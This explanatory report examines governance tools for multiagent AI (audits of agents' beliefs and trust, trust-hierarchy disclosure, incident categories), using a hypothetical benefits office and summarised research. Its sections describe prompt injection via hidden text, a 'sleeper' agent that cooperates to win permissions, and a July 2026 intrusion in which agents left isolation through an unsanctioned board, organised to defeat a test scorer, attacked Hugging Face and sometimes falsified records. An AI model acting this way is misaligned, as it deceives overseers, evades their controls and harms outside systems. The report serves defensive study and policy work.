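# Cognitive security audits, trust-hierarchy disclosure and incident categories for high-risk multiagent AI

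## Agents that delegate to agents, and three proposed policy tools

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as databases, email or payment software. A multiagent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or tasks, run by one organisation or several. People read few of those messages, so the agents decide whose information to accept and whose requests to carry out. To govern these systems, researchers and policy bodies have begun to propose audits of how agents form beliefs and decide whom to trust, disclosure of who may instruct whom, and reporting categories for failures that arise between agents.

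*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a study by the research group Gradient, describes such agents as language models combined with software "scaffolding" (tools, communication protocols and memory that retains context). They give organisations more flexibility than older automation but are often less predictable. Some can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the set of agents in a system may change while it runs.

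An agent delegates when it passes a task to another agent, along with some of the permissions needed to do it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents together, includes a sample record of a planning agent letting a summarising agent read a case and write a summary. The summarising agent may not change the case or reach an outside network, and its permission expires at a set time. The record also includes the identifiers of the earlier delegation and the original request, so an investigator can trace the chain back to its start.

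### A benefits office with five agents

A hypothetical public office in an EU country uses AI agents to process housing support claims. An intake agent receives applications and opens a case. A document-reading agent extracts facts from payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreements. A decision agent asks a verification agent to check those facts against employers' records, then applies the eligibility rules. An outside contractor runs the verification agent on its own servers and under its own security rules. If the decision agent grants a claim, a payment agent sends the money. Human case officers handle appeals and any case the decision agent marks as unusual.

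Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies. The document-reading agent reports her last wage correctly. The verification agent replies that the employer's records confirm the wage, and adds that a second adult with an income lives at her address. Nobody had asked about the household, and the added information is wrong because the contractor's address data are two years old. The decision agent has no instruction to treat unrequested information from the contractor differently from an answer, so it accepts the second income as fact and refuses the claim.

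Every agent here could pass a test of its own task. The document-reading agent read accurately, the verification agent checked the wage it had to check, and the decision agent applied the rules correctly to the facts it received. The fault lies in what one agent accepted from another. An attacker could deliberately cause a similar failure through prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in content so that an agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The hidden instructions might be just a line of white text on a scanned tenancy agreement.

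### Authority and trust

The contractor's agent had no permission to refuse a claim, but its remark determined the outcome of one. Authority is what credentials and access rules permit an agent to do. Trust is how readily one agent accepts another's claims or instructions, regardless of the other's formal authority. A system's trust hierarchy is the full pattern of who may instruct, inform or overrule whom, including both people and agents. In the office, for example, a case officer can overrule the decision agent, which can instruct the payment agent.

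Strict control of authority solves part of the problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which messages from sub-agents count as data, never as authorisation, and permission comes only from signed records held by the surrounding infrastructure. Under that rule, the verification agent could not order a payment, however persuasive its message. But the rule would not have helped the applicant, because the decision agent was authorised to refuse claims and the only problem was that the facts it relied on were false.

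An agent can also keep high privileges after poor inputs have lowered the confidence it deserves. *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorisation in language-model agents, traces security violations to this situation. It proposes dividing the trust available for an action by the risk the action carries. An agent may act alone when the ratio is comfortably high, and the system blocks the action when the ratio is too low, for instance below 1. The same confirmation from the contractor might then be enough to send a reminder letter but not to stop someone's rent. The main difficulty is assigning a number to trust. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* rejects a universal reputation score and proposes evaluating trust afresh for each purpose and context.

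Other writers tie the two notions more closely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines trust as the delegating agent's degree of belief that another agent can do a task within the task's explicit limits and implicit intent, and lets that belief inform how much authority the other agent receives. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) summarises an account by Qi and colleagues that divides trust into strength (how readily an agent accepts claims), scope (what that acceptance authorises) and revocability (how fast someone can withdraw the permissions). These designs are reasonable, but they make it easy to overlook an agent with much influence and few permissions, such as the contractor's agent in the office.

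That agent also belongs to another organisation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers what happens when one organisation's system receives a trust score computed in another. If the system accepts the score blindly, it also accepts a judgement made under the other organisation's norms. The paper argues that a system should refuse to act on such a score if it cannot assess it for itself. This would keep the benefits office from relying on a score it hasn't verified, but claimants would go unpaid while they waited for an independent check.

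### Two meanings of "cognitive security"

In its older and more common use, "cognitive security" means protecting human judgement from manipulation and has nothing to do with AI agents. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (2023) puts the exploitation and defence of human cognition at the centre of the field. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, define it as the degree to which people rely on true and useful information over other information when making judgements and decisions. They note that most current descriptions come from military settings. Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026) belongs to this military tradition and aims to protect the integrity of decision-making before an adversary can exploit a weakness.

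*Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) reviews definitions of "cognitive security" and notes that a smaller body of work uses the term for building human-like reasoning into cyber-defence software. It also cites Ask and colleagues' definition, "trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against unauthorised influence or access, which is broad enough to cover any species or machine.

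For agents, cognitive security means protecting their beliefs, goals and trust decisions from manipulation. *SoK* uses "belief" to mean an agent's representation of the outside world, drawn from the information in its context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. In the benefits office, the decision agent needs protection from planted or careless messages, and the case officer who reviews its reasons needs protection from being misled by a fluent summary of a mistake.

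The use of "cognitive security" for AI agents is recent. Aydin (2025), an independent researcher, proposed "cognitive cybersecurity" in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* as a discipline for protecting AI reasoning from attackers who use only legitimate inputs and break no access control. The paper draws on 12,180 trials across seven model architectures. Prompts that pressed a model to verify information made no measurable difference in some architectures and raised vulnerability by 135% in others. The largest reduction in vulnerability, 96%, came from a defence against a different weakness, emotional framing, so the abstract is wrong to present the two figures as the range of effects of "identical defenses". The finding on verification prompts still counts against certifying a defence once and installing it everywhere, and Aydin uses it to argue for "Cognitive Penetration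 Testing" before deployment. However, the trials tested individual models, not agents that pass messages to one another.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) examines groups of agents. It starts from the premise that agents' beliefs can drift, that agents can manipulate their peers or collude, and that existing lists of software vulnerabilities mostly omit such behaviour.

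The most formal version is Friedman's *Cognitive Integrity Framework*, a three-part series whose first part appeared on 28 January 2026 on Zenodo, an open repository where researchers deposit their own work. It addresses the manipulation of reasoning, rather than the corruption of data, when agents delegate to other agents and form beliefs about one another's beliefs. The framework includes a rule that reduces trust with each further delegation, and a scale of five adversaries, from outsiders to threats affecting the whole system. It also adapts "Byzantine fault tolerance", which keeps a system correct even when some components send false messages, to agents that seem to work normally but hold corrupted beliefs. Its defences include provenance tracking, which records where information came from, and "belief sandboxing". The framework aims to maintain belief integrity, goal preservation and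 limits on trust, which are close to what a cognitive security audit would examine.

It is unclear how far the series supports any policy. In its public record, Friedman describes Part 2 as computational validation and implementation, and Part 3 as "practical deployment guidance". The record includes no audit requirement, disclosure duty or incident category. It is evidence for a vocabulary and a set of formal claims, but includes no trial in a working organisation.

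Some of the people who would have to apply these ideas doubt that a new discipline is necessary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in May 2026, advises organisations to handle AI security within established cyber security frameworks and not as a standalone field. This is reasonable, since stolen credentials and excessive permissions cause trouble with or without a language model. But one of its hypothetical scenarios shows the limits of familiar controls. Other agents come to rely on a procurement agent and implicitly trust its actions. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. An auditor who checked only identities and permissions after such an attack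 would find a valid identity acting within its permissions.

### What "high-risk" means, and from when

In European law, "high-risk" is a legal class rather than a measurement of danger. The EU AI Act of 2024 permits high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because it is a stand-alone system with a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education or access to essential services. The duties fall on both the provider and the deployer. The provider either develops a system or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its authority. An office that buys and uses AI agents is a deployer, but if it commissions the agents and runs them under its own name, it is also a provider.

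The benefits office's use of AI falls under Annex III, point 5(a) (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and to grant, reduce or revoke them. The point also covers systems used on an authority's behalf, so the work stays in the high-risk class even if the office hires a contractor. According to the Act's *Recital 58*, the reason is that applicants typically depend on these benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

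It is less clear how the class applies to each of the five agents. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. The draft's examples of systems outside point 5(a) include one that merely indicates which body or official should assess an application. An intake agent that did only this would fall outside the class if it stood alone. But according to Enzai, a compliance company that quotes the draft, the Commission would treat agentic systems as one system where their linked actions serve "in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". Gowling WLG, a law firm, also reads the draft to mean that splitting a system into modules will not avoid the classification.

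On that reading, the whole office, including the intake agent, is one high-risk system. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the guidelines are non-binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the reading is not settled law. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026. The decision agent would be high-risk under either approach.

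The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. A benefits office that starts using its agents in late 2026 will therefore run a high-risk system for more than a year before the main duties apply.

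The cyber agencies' guidance is much more restrictive. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate, advise organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A system that reads bank statements and decides whether someone can pay the rent plainly falls outside that advice. However, the advice is voluntary, and none of the agencies is from an EU country. The guidance also opens by observing that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations are already deploying agents in sensitive fields, and the three tools would matter most for these deployments.

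### The three tools

A cognitive security audit is an independent examination of how the agents in a system form beliefs, keep their goals and extend trust.

A trust-hierarchy disclosure is a statement of who may instruct, inform or overrule whom in a system. Its audience may be a regulator, a business partner, affected people or the public.

In a reporting scheme, an incident category determines whether an organisation must report an event and what information it must give. The proposal would add categories for failures that arise between agents.

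None of the three is yet a legal duty in this form, but there are related proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, on principles for governing multi-agent AI, calls for tests of how agents behave towards other systems, including under adversarial influence, and for ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introducing its *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a follow-up to Gradient's earlier study, warns of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The refused housing claim is a small example, because the office holds the decision, the contractor holds the stale address data, and neither can see the whole error from its own records. Article 73 of the AI Act does require serious incidents to be reported, but a commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that its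 current framing misses the harm that interactions between agents can do to collective interests.

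## How trust passes between agents and how it fails

In the housing case, a single request and reply between the decision agent and the contractor's verification agent led to a refused claim because the address data was stale. Ordinary security controls cover most of such an exchange, but not the step where the decision agent accepts the reply as true.

### One delegation, step by step

The decision agent first asks the verification agent to confirm that this applicant earned this wage from this employer. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility for the outcome as well as splitting up work. The paper warns that a capable agent may overestimate what another agent knows and send it a vague request. The other agent may then go along with the request, because language models tend to follow instructions and agree. The office's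 request was vague in this way, since it did not tell the verification agent to check only the wage.

The office then passes on the permissions the task needs. Suppose a credential lets the verification agent see only the applicant's name, address and stated wage from the case file, for one hour. The agent looks up the wage and sends back its message. The office's software can confirm that the message came from the contractor and that nobody altered it on the way. Both checks succeed because the contractor's agent did write the sentence about a second adult.

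Finally, the decision agent reads the reply in the same context window as the payslip and the eligibility rules. Unless the designers have built a separate place for unconfirmed claims, nothing distinguishes the claim about the household from the one about the wage. The agent therefore counts the second income as fact, although nobody has stolen a credential or exceeded a permission. An attacker who wanted the same refusal could corrupt the contractor's address data without touching the office's systems, and every identity check would still succeed.

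Longer delegation chains make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that someone carries out without critical thought. In current AI systems, that range includes nearly everything that safety filters and system instructions do not forbid. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a slight misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The paper proposes that agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person. That would help with ambiguous requests, but it would not catch a clearly stated error like the one in the contractor's reply.

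According to the same paper, an agent can safely delegate to a stranger if it can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof. A wage is almost as easy to check, because the office holds the payslip. It is much harder to check who lives at an address, so the office has to rely on trust for that claim, even though it deserved the least trust.

### A rule that lowers trust with distance

The *Cognitive Integrity Framework* reduces trust with each further delegation. In its "Trust Calculus", trust decays as δ^d, where δ (delta) can be read as the share of trust, between 0 and 1, that survives one delegation, and d as the number of delegations in the chain. This is meant to prevent "trust amplification", in which a claim gains credibility merely by passing through more agents.

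Suppose an office sets δ at 0.8, a value chosen here only for illustration. The most trust it can place in a claim is then:

| Delegations (d) | Calculation | Ceiling on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.41 |

If the office acts only on claims with a trust of at least 0.5, it can accept a claim after three delegations but not after four. This limit depends heavily on δ. It rises to six delegations when δ is 0.9 and falls to one when δ is 0.7. An office would need evidence about its own agents to choose a value for δ.

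Alongside the decay rule, the framework includes a "Defense Composition Algebra", which describes how the chances of detecting an attack combine when a system has several defences. For example, if one filter misses a fifth of false messages and a second, independent filter misses a fifth of those that remain, 4% get past both. The framework also derives a trade-off between stealth and impact, which limits how much damage an attack can do while staying hidden.

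The decay rule would not have helped the housing applicant. The contractor's agent was one delegation away from the decision agent, so its claim had a ceiling of 0.80, well above the threshold. Even if the contractor had obtained the address data through three more of its own agents, the office would have counted only one delegation unless the contractor disclosed the others. Calculating d therefore requires a reliable record of the whole delegation chain.

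Distance is also a rough guide to reliability. An agent that checks a claim against the original payslip makes the claim more credible, yet the rule lowers the claim's ceiling as if the agent had only repeated it. Multiplying by 0.8 at each step makes most sense if every agent has an independent chance of passing the claim on correctly, but agents that use the same model or the same stale database are likely to make the same mistakes. Google Research's *A Multi-Layered Framework for Behavioral Governance of Non-Deterministic AI Agents* (2026), a patent, avoids the problem of distance by reducing an agent's authority when confidence drops, although nothing in the housing exchange would have lowered anyone's confidence.

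The rule makes two further assumptions, that one number can represent trust and that agents will behave as the number requires.

### Whether agents act on a trust score

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025; cited in later work as Qi and colleagues) tested how a trust score changes what one agent tells another. A "keeper" agent held sensitive information, and a "seeker" agent asked it for help. In one scenario, the seeker played a project manager who needed the team's total staff costs for a budget. The total was enough for the task, so the researchers counted an over-exposure if the keeper added names, salaries or home addresses. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the output included more than the task required.

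The researchers set the keeper's trust in the seeker at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea archaeology project and a Mars colony, with four models and three software frameworks for coordinating agents. The over-exposure rates in AgentScope, the main framework, were as follows:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
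| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The trust that helps agents cooperate also leads them to give away more than they should, which Xu and colleagues call the trust-vulnerability paradox. Most of the danger came from ordinary cooperation. Unexpected or urgent requests produced a rate of 0.41, while open attempts at impersonation produced 0.20 because the keeper could recognise them more easily.

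The results are a problem for any rule that relies on a trust score, because the same score produced different rates of over-exposure in different models and coordinating frameworks. GPT and Llama-3-8B began at the same rate, but at a trust of 0.9 Llama-3-8B over-exposed information in 71% of conversations and GPT in 41%. At the lowest trust setting, 0.1, DeepSeek's rate was 12% in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen. The AutoGen rate was almost as high as DeepSeek's rate in AgentScope at the middle trust setting. An office can infer little from a trust ceiling of 0.41 after four delegations until someone has measured how its own agents behave at that score.

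However, the paradox is less surprising than the experiment makes it seem, because some of the increase in leakage was built into the design. The trust score worked partly by changing how strictly the keeper refused requests and how much detail it added. Results also varied a good deal between scenarios. In one company scenario on AutoGen, the rate fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at high trust. Many of the rates for single scenarios are exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each is based on few conversations.

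The evidence for the benefits of trust is weaker still. The paper reports that higher trust improved task success, but its success figures for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to that model's over-exposure rates, and its two core metrics both measure exposure. The experiment supports the claim that trust settings affect disclosure, but it hardly shows what an organisation would lose by lowering trust. It also doesn't directly address the housing error, which arose from what an agent accepted, because it measured what an agent gave away.

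The researchers tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. Splitting sensitive information among several keepers reduced Llama-3-8B's over-exposure rate at high trust from 0.71 to 0.38, but raised it at low trust from 0.05 to 0.15 because the study's strict measure counted the extra exchanges between keepers as slight exposures. Adding a "guardian" agent that checked messages before release reduced Llama-3-8B's high-trust rate to 0.36. Either defence reduced DeepSeek's high-trust rate from 0.50 to about 0.40. Both defences are worth having, but with either one, the models still over-exposed information in more than a third of high-trust conversations, which makes them unfit to handle bank statements.

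### Five scores instead of one

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* attributes the paradox to the use of a single score. It considers a "sleeper" agent that cooperates until it is trusted enough to receive dangerous permissions. Such an agent can remain agreeable while its statements become unreliable, and a system that monitors only its behaviour will miss the change.

The design keeps five scores for each agent. Epistemic reliability reflects whether the agent's statements prove correct, and the other four cover its behaviour, its role, its social conduct and its standing under institutional rules. Each score rises when the agent passes a check and falls when it fails one, and a failure can count for more than a success. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure has weight ω, its score settles at ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)). If failures count three times as much as successes (ω =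 3), an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

A low score then pulls down the scores that depend on it. If a layer has its own score T and depends on a lower layer with score t, its effective score is T × (1 − c(1 − t)), where c is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. For example, an agent with a behavioural score of 0.9 and an epistemic score of 0.13 has an effective behavioural score of about 0.12 under full dependence (c = 1). The system combines the five results and grants a permission only while the combined score and any specially required scores stay above set thresholds. It repeats the calculation at every step, so a permission lapses soon after trust falls.

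The paper proves that good behaviour cannot compensate indefinitely for a collapse in reliability. The protection this gives depends on how strongly the combined score leans towards the weakest layer. With five equally weighted layers and a mild lean (a power mean of order −1), the combined score can be at most five times the failing one. If the failing score is 0.2, that limit is 1, which rules out nothing, so the designer has to rely on the thresholds for individual scores. With a stronger lean (order −5), the limit falls to about 1.4 times the failing score, which is low enough to be useful.

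The evidence consists of proofs and a numerical study of the formulas. The bounds held in 20,000 random draws, and the predicted scores matched the simulated ones to within 0.007. This shows that the formulas work as intended, but not that anyone can measure the five scores in a working system. The proofs also assume that every layer has a check that gives an informative, if noisy, signal. In the housing claim, the office had no such check on the contractor's address data. A single epistemic score might also have been high despite the contractor's poor record on addresses, because it would have combined that record with an excellent one on wages.

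### Permissions that cannot grow

Other designs limit what agents can do, because agents will sometimes believe the wrong thing. In *Bounded Agents*, the infrastructure that holds the permissions also calculates what each agent may pass on. A set of permissions specifies the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform.

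When an agent delegates, the software keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that both the delegating agent's permissions and the new agent's role allow. For example, if the decision agent may read wage records and case files, and delegates to the verification agent, whose role covers wage records and address records, the delegation covers only wage records. The software also merges the two lists of forbidden combinations. Restrictions can accumulate along the chain, and no later agent can remove one.

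The list of forbidden combinations deals with a weakness in ordinary access control. An agent may have good reason to read confidential documents and to send external email, but by doing both it can leak the documents without breaking the rules for either action. The software therefore checks each action against what has already happened in the session.

The paper proves that the damage within an agent's reach cannot increase at any delegation. Part of the proof concerns a damage budget, in which each new agent inherits the amount that earlier agents have already used, so an agent cannot refill its allowance by delegating. This limit differs in two ways from trust that decays with distance. First, ten agents in a row can keep the same narrow permission if their roles all require it, whereas the decay rule at δ = 0.8 would stop them after three. Second, the limit holds even if an attacker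 controls an agent completely, because the agent cannot choose to ignore it.

*Bounded Agents* tested the design on 3,154 instances, some of them drawn from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of attacks on agents. The compromised-model tests inserted the attacker's action directly, as though the model had already obeyed. In AgentDojo, the design cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four subject areas. It also blocked all 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent. A check that compared each action with the declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. A separate set of 99 scenarios tested chains of two to eight delegations.

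With the protection in place, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. For a benefits office, that could mean a noticeable number of valid claims waiting for a human officer. The guarantees also assume that the attacker cannot compromise the controlling software, and the basic case allows for only one compromised participant.

The paper explicitly does not address whether a permitted action is the right one, so the design would still let the housing refusal through. The contractor's address data also sit on the contractor's own servers, where the office's software cannot restrict their use. Similarly, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* judges that having one authority watch the whole chain while agents work is highly effective within a single trust domain, meaning a set of systems under common rules and control. The paper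 also discusses the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which cryptographically records that every step goes back to a human authorisation. Such a record would show that the office had properly asked the contractor to check a wage, but not whether the answer was true.

### One malicious agent in a chain

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) measured what one dishonest agent can do to a group of honest ones. In a hop-by-hop system, each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then passes the rest to another agent of its choice. The agents may belong to different operators, and none sees the whole plan.

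The attacker in these experiments could send, ignore or delay messages, but could not forge messages from other agents, alter those agents or observe the whole network. The researchers used a set of tasks called HiddenBench and two models, gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B. In the worst cases, a single malicious agent caused every task to fail, multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 7.7 and made tasks take 3.2 times as long. It also extracted up to 94% of the relevant past tasks that honest agents had stored in memory. These are maximum figures for particular attacks, and a typical attack would do less.

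Laws and colleagues point out that limiting an agent's authority does not show whether it has done its task faithfully. Their defence gives every action a signed record that no agent can later deny. An auditor then looks for misconduct using cryptographic checks and a language model's reading of the record. It detected 98% of the attacks and attributed them to the right agent, including attacks that broke none of the protocol's rules.

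That is a strong result for investigators, but the auditor works from a record of past events, so a claimant might learn who caused the refusal only after missing the rent. The study also assumed that malicious agents did not cooperate with each other and that all other agents followed the protocol honestly. It did not test whether the auditor could recognise an honest agent that had passed on bad data, as the contractor's agent did.

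### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, hundreds of the company's agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident contradicted the assumption that misbehaving agents act alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A legal commentary on Mondaq compared the incident with two others that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that summer, and found that none of the three had occurred in ordinary commercial deployment.

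The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

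A hierarchy formed on the board within a day. The agent that had started it handed its accumulated work to a newer agent, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls "the new boss". This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor. The agents also adopted conventions for claiming ownership of shared tools and for telling one another to hold or stop, but these sometimes failed and led to conflict.

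None of these agents had formal authority over another. OpenAI had not told them to cooperate, and no credential required an agent to accept an assignment. The hierarchy consisted entirely of trust, so a map of permissions would have shown many unconnected agents.

A false belief also shaped much of what the agents did. Many of them had been given tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon found one, but they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers and disqualify them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the cheat would have worked. The founding agent included the mistaken belief in its handover, and its successor organised hundreds of agents to defeat the check. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to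 learn how the scorer worked.

The belief began with the agents' reading of a research paper about the test, so there was no attacker to catch. Trust that decays with distance would not have restrained it much either, because a message on a shared board reaches every reader in one step. At δ = 0.8, each reader could still give the message a trust of 0.80, however many agents read it.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. This resembles the over-helpful keeper in Xu and colleagues' experiment, although these agents also shared an interest in passing an impossible test.

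OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August, of 37 and 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside report is unusually open about its limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators spent six days on site. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The overall counts seem sound, but finer figures, such as the share of assignments that came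 from one agent, are estimates.

The period also excludes the origin of the behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's report, says that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the intrusion, and that OpenAI considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the system-level guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm the report's claims, including this one.

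## What a cognitive security audit would examine

After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators had to work out from more than a thousand transcripts why hundreds of agents believed in a check that did not exist. A cognitive security auditor would ask the same kind of question earlier, preferably before anyone was harmed. Such audits are still only a proposal, based on ideas from several research groups.

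The auditor examines what the agents believe, what goals they pursue and which sources they trust. In the benefits office, the auditor would ask where the decision agent got the idea that a second adult lived with the applicant, and why it accepted an unrequested remark. The auditor would also check the agent's goal. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* gives the example of an agent that comes to treat closing a ticket as its goal instead of resolving the incident behind it. A decision agent could similarly drift towards closing cases quickly.

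*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "belief" to mean a commitment that a system stores, updates and acts on. It does not claim that language models believe things as people do. This definition suits an auditor because stored commitments can leave records.

An audit would mainly examine message logs, memory, permissions and test runs. The logs show what other agents told the decision agent, and its memory shows what it retained. Its permissions show what it could do if it acted on a false belief. Only test runs show how it reacts to a false claim it has not seen before.

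An auditor needs a threshold, such as "a false document changes fewer than 1 in 100 decisions", to give a simple pass or fail. A graded finding can also reflect how good the evidence is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing agents that grades the whole body of evidence by the weakest record the auditor's opinion depends on. Excellent logs from the office would not make up for an unverifiable statement from the contractor if the opinion relied on both.

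### How it differs from other tests

In a penetration test, a tester tries to break into a system. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which the tester runs a system before deployment with its usual workflows and defences in place, and looks for violations such as tool misuse, unexpected code execution and abuse of privileges. The housing refusal involved none of these, so a tester might find nothing wrong. The tester in *AgentLens* is also typically a maintainer or in-house engineer, whereas a cognitive security auditor is independent by definition.

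A model evaluation measures how a model performs on set tasks, usually without the memory, tools and other agents it will have when deployed. *AgentAudit* (2026) examines the record of an agent's whole run, including its plans, memory use and tool calls. But it leaves delegation and messages between agents, where the housing error arose, to future work.

Continuous monitoring of the live system can catch failures that no tester thought of, but an operator cannot ethically feed false documents into real people's claims to see what happens. An auditor can feed them into a test copy of the system instead. However, the audit describes the system on the day of the test, and a new model or contractor can make it out of date.

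### An audit of the benefits office

The auditor first maps who relies on whom. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* lists what to collect: every agent's identity, tools, credentials and memory; the delegation chain; and who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. The auditor checks this information against contracts, payment records and the systems that issue credentials. The map also includes any AI agents the auditor uses to read the logs.

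For a cognitive audit, the map must also show influence. The contractor's agent cannot instruct the decision agent, so a map of permissions alone would omit its influence over household facts. The auditor can find that influence by checking which messages preceded past refusals. The protocol also records which models the agents use. If the document-reading agent and the verification agent run on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and an auditing agent on that model may overlook the same mistakes.

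Next, the auditor traces a refused claim back through the second income and the contractor's message to the stale address record. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph for this, called Agent-BOM, which links a false message to the agent that trusted it, the memory that stored it and the action that followed. The graph has gaps wherever the software keeps only coarse logs. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), records of handoffs between agents are often missing or weak. If the benefits office's records go back no further than the contractor's message, the auditor should report that the household claim has no verifiable origin, which is a serious finding in itself.

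The auditor needs the original messages, because an agent's summary may leave things out. Coalition for Secure AI's *When the Bots Run the Incident Response* warns that a compromised agent may have worked in side channels that no human saw, in which case the summary in the main channel is "a curated version of events".

The auditor then sets up a test copy of the office with invented claimants and plants a false document, perhaps a tenancy agreement that names a second adult. The auditor runs each claim with and without the document to tell whether the document caused a refusal. Testing the contractor's stale data in the same way requires a copy of the contractor's system. A simulated contractor would be easier to arrange, but it would show only how the office reacts to bad data, not how often the contractor supplies it.

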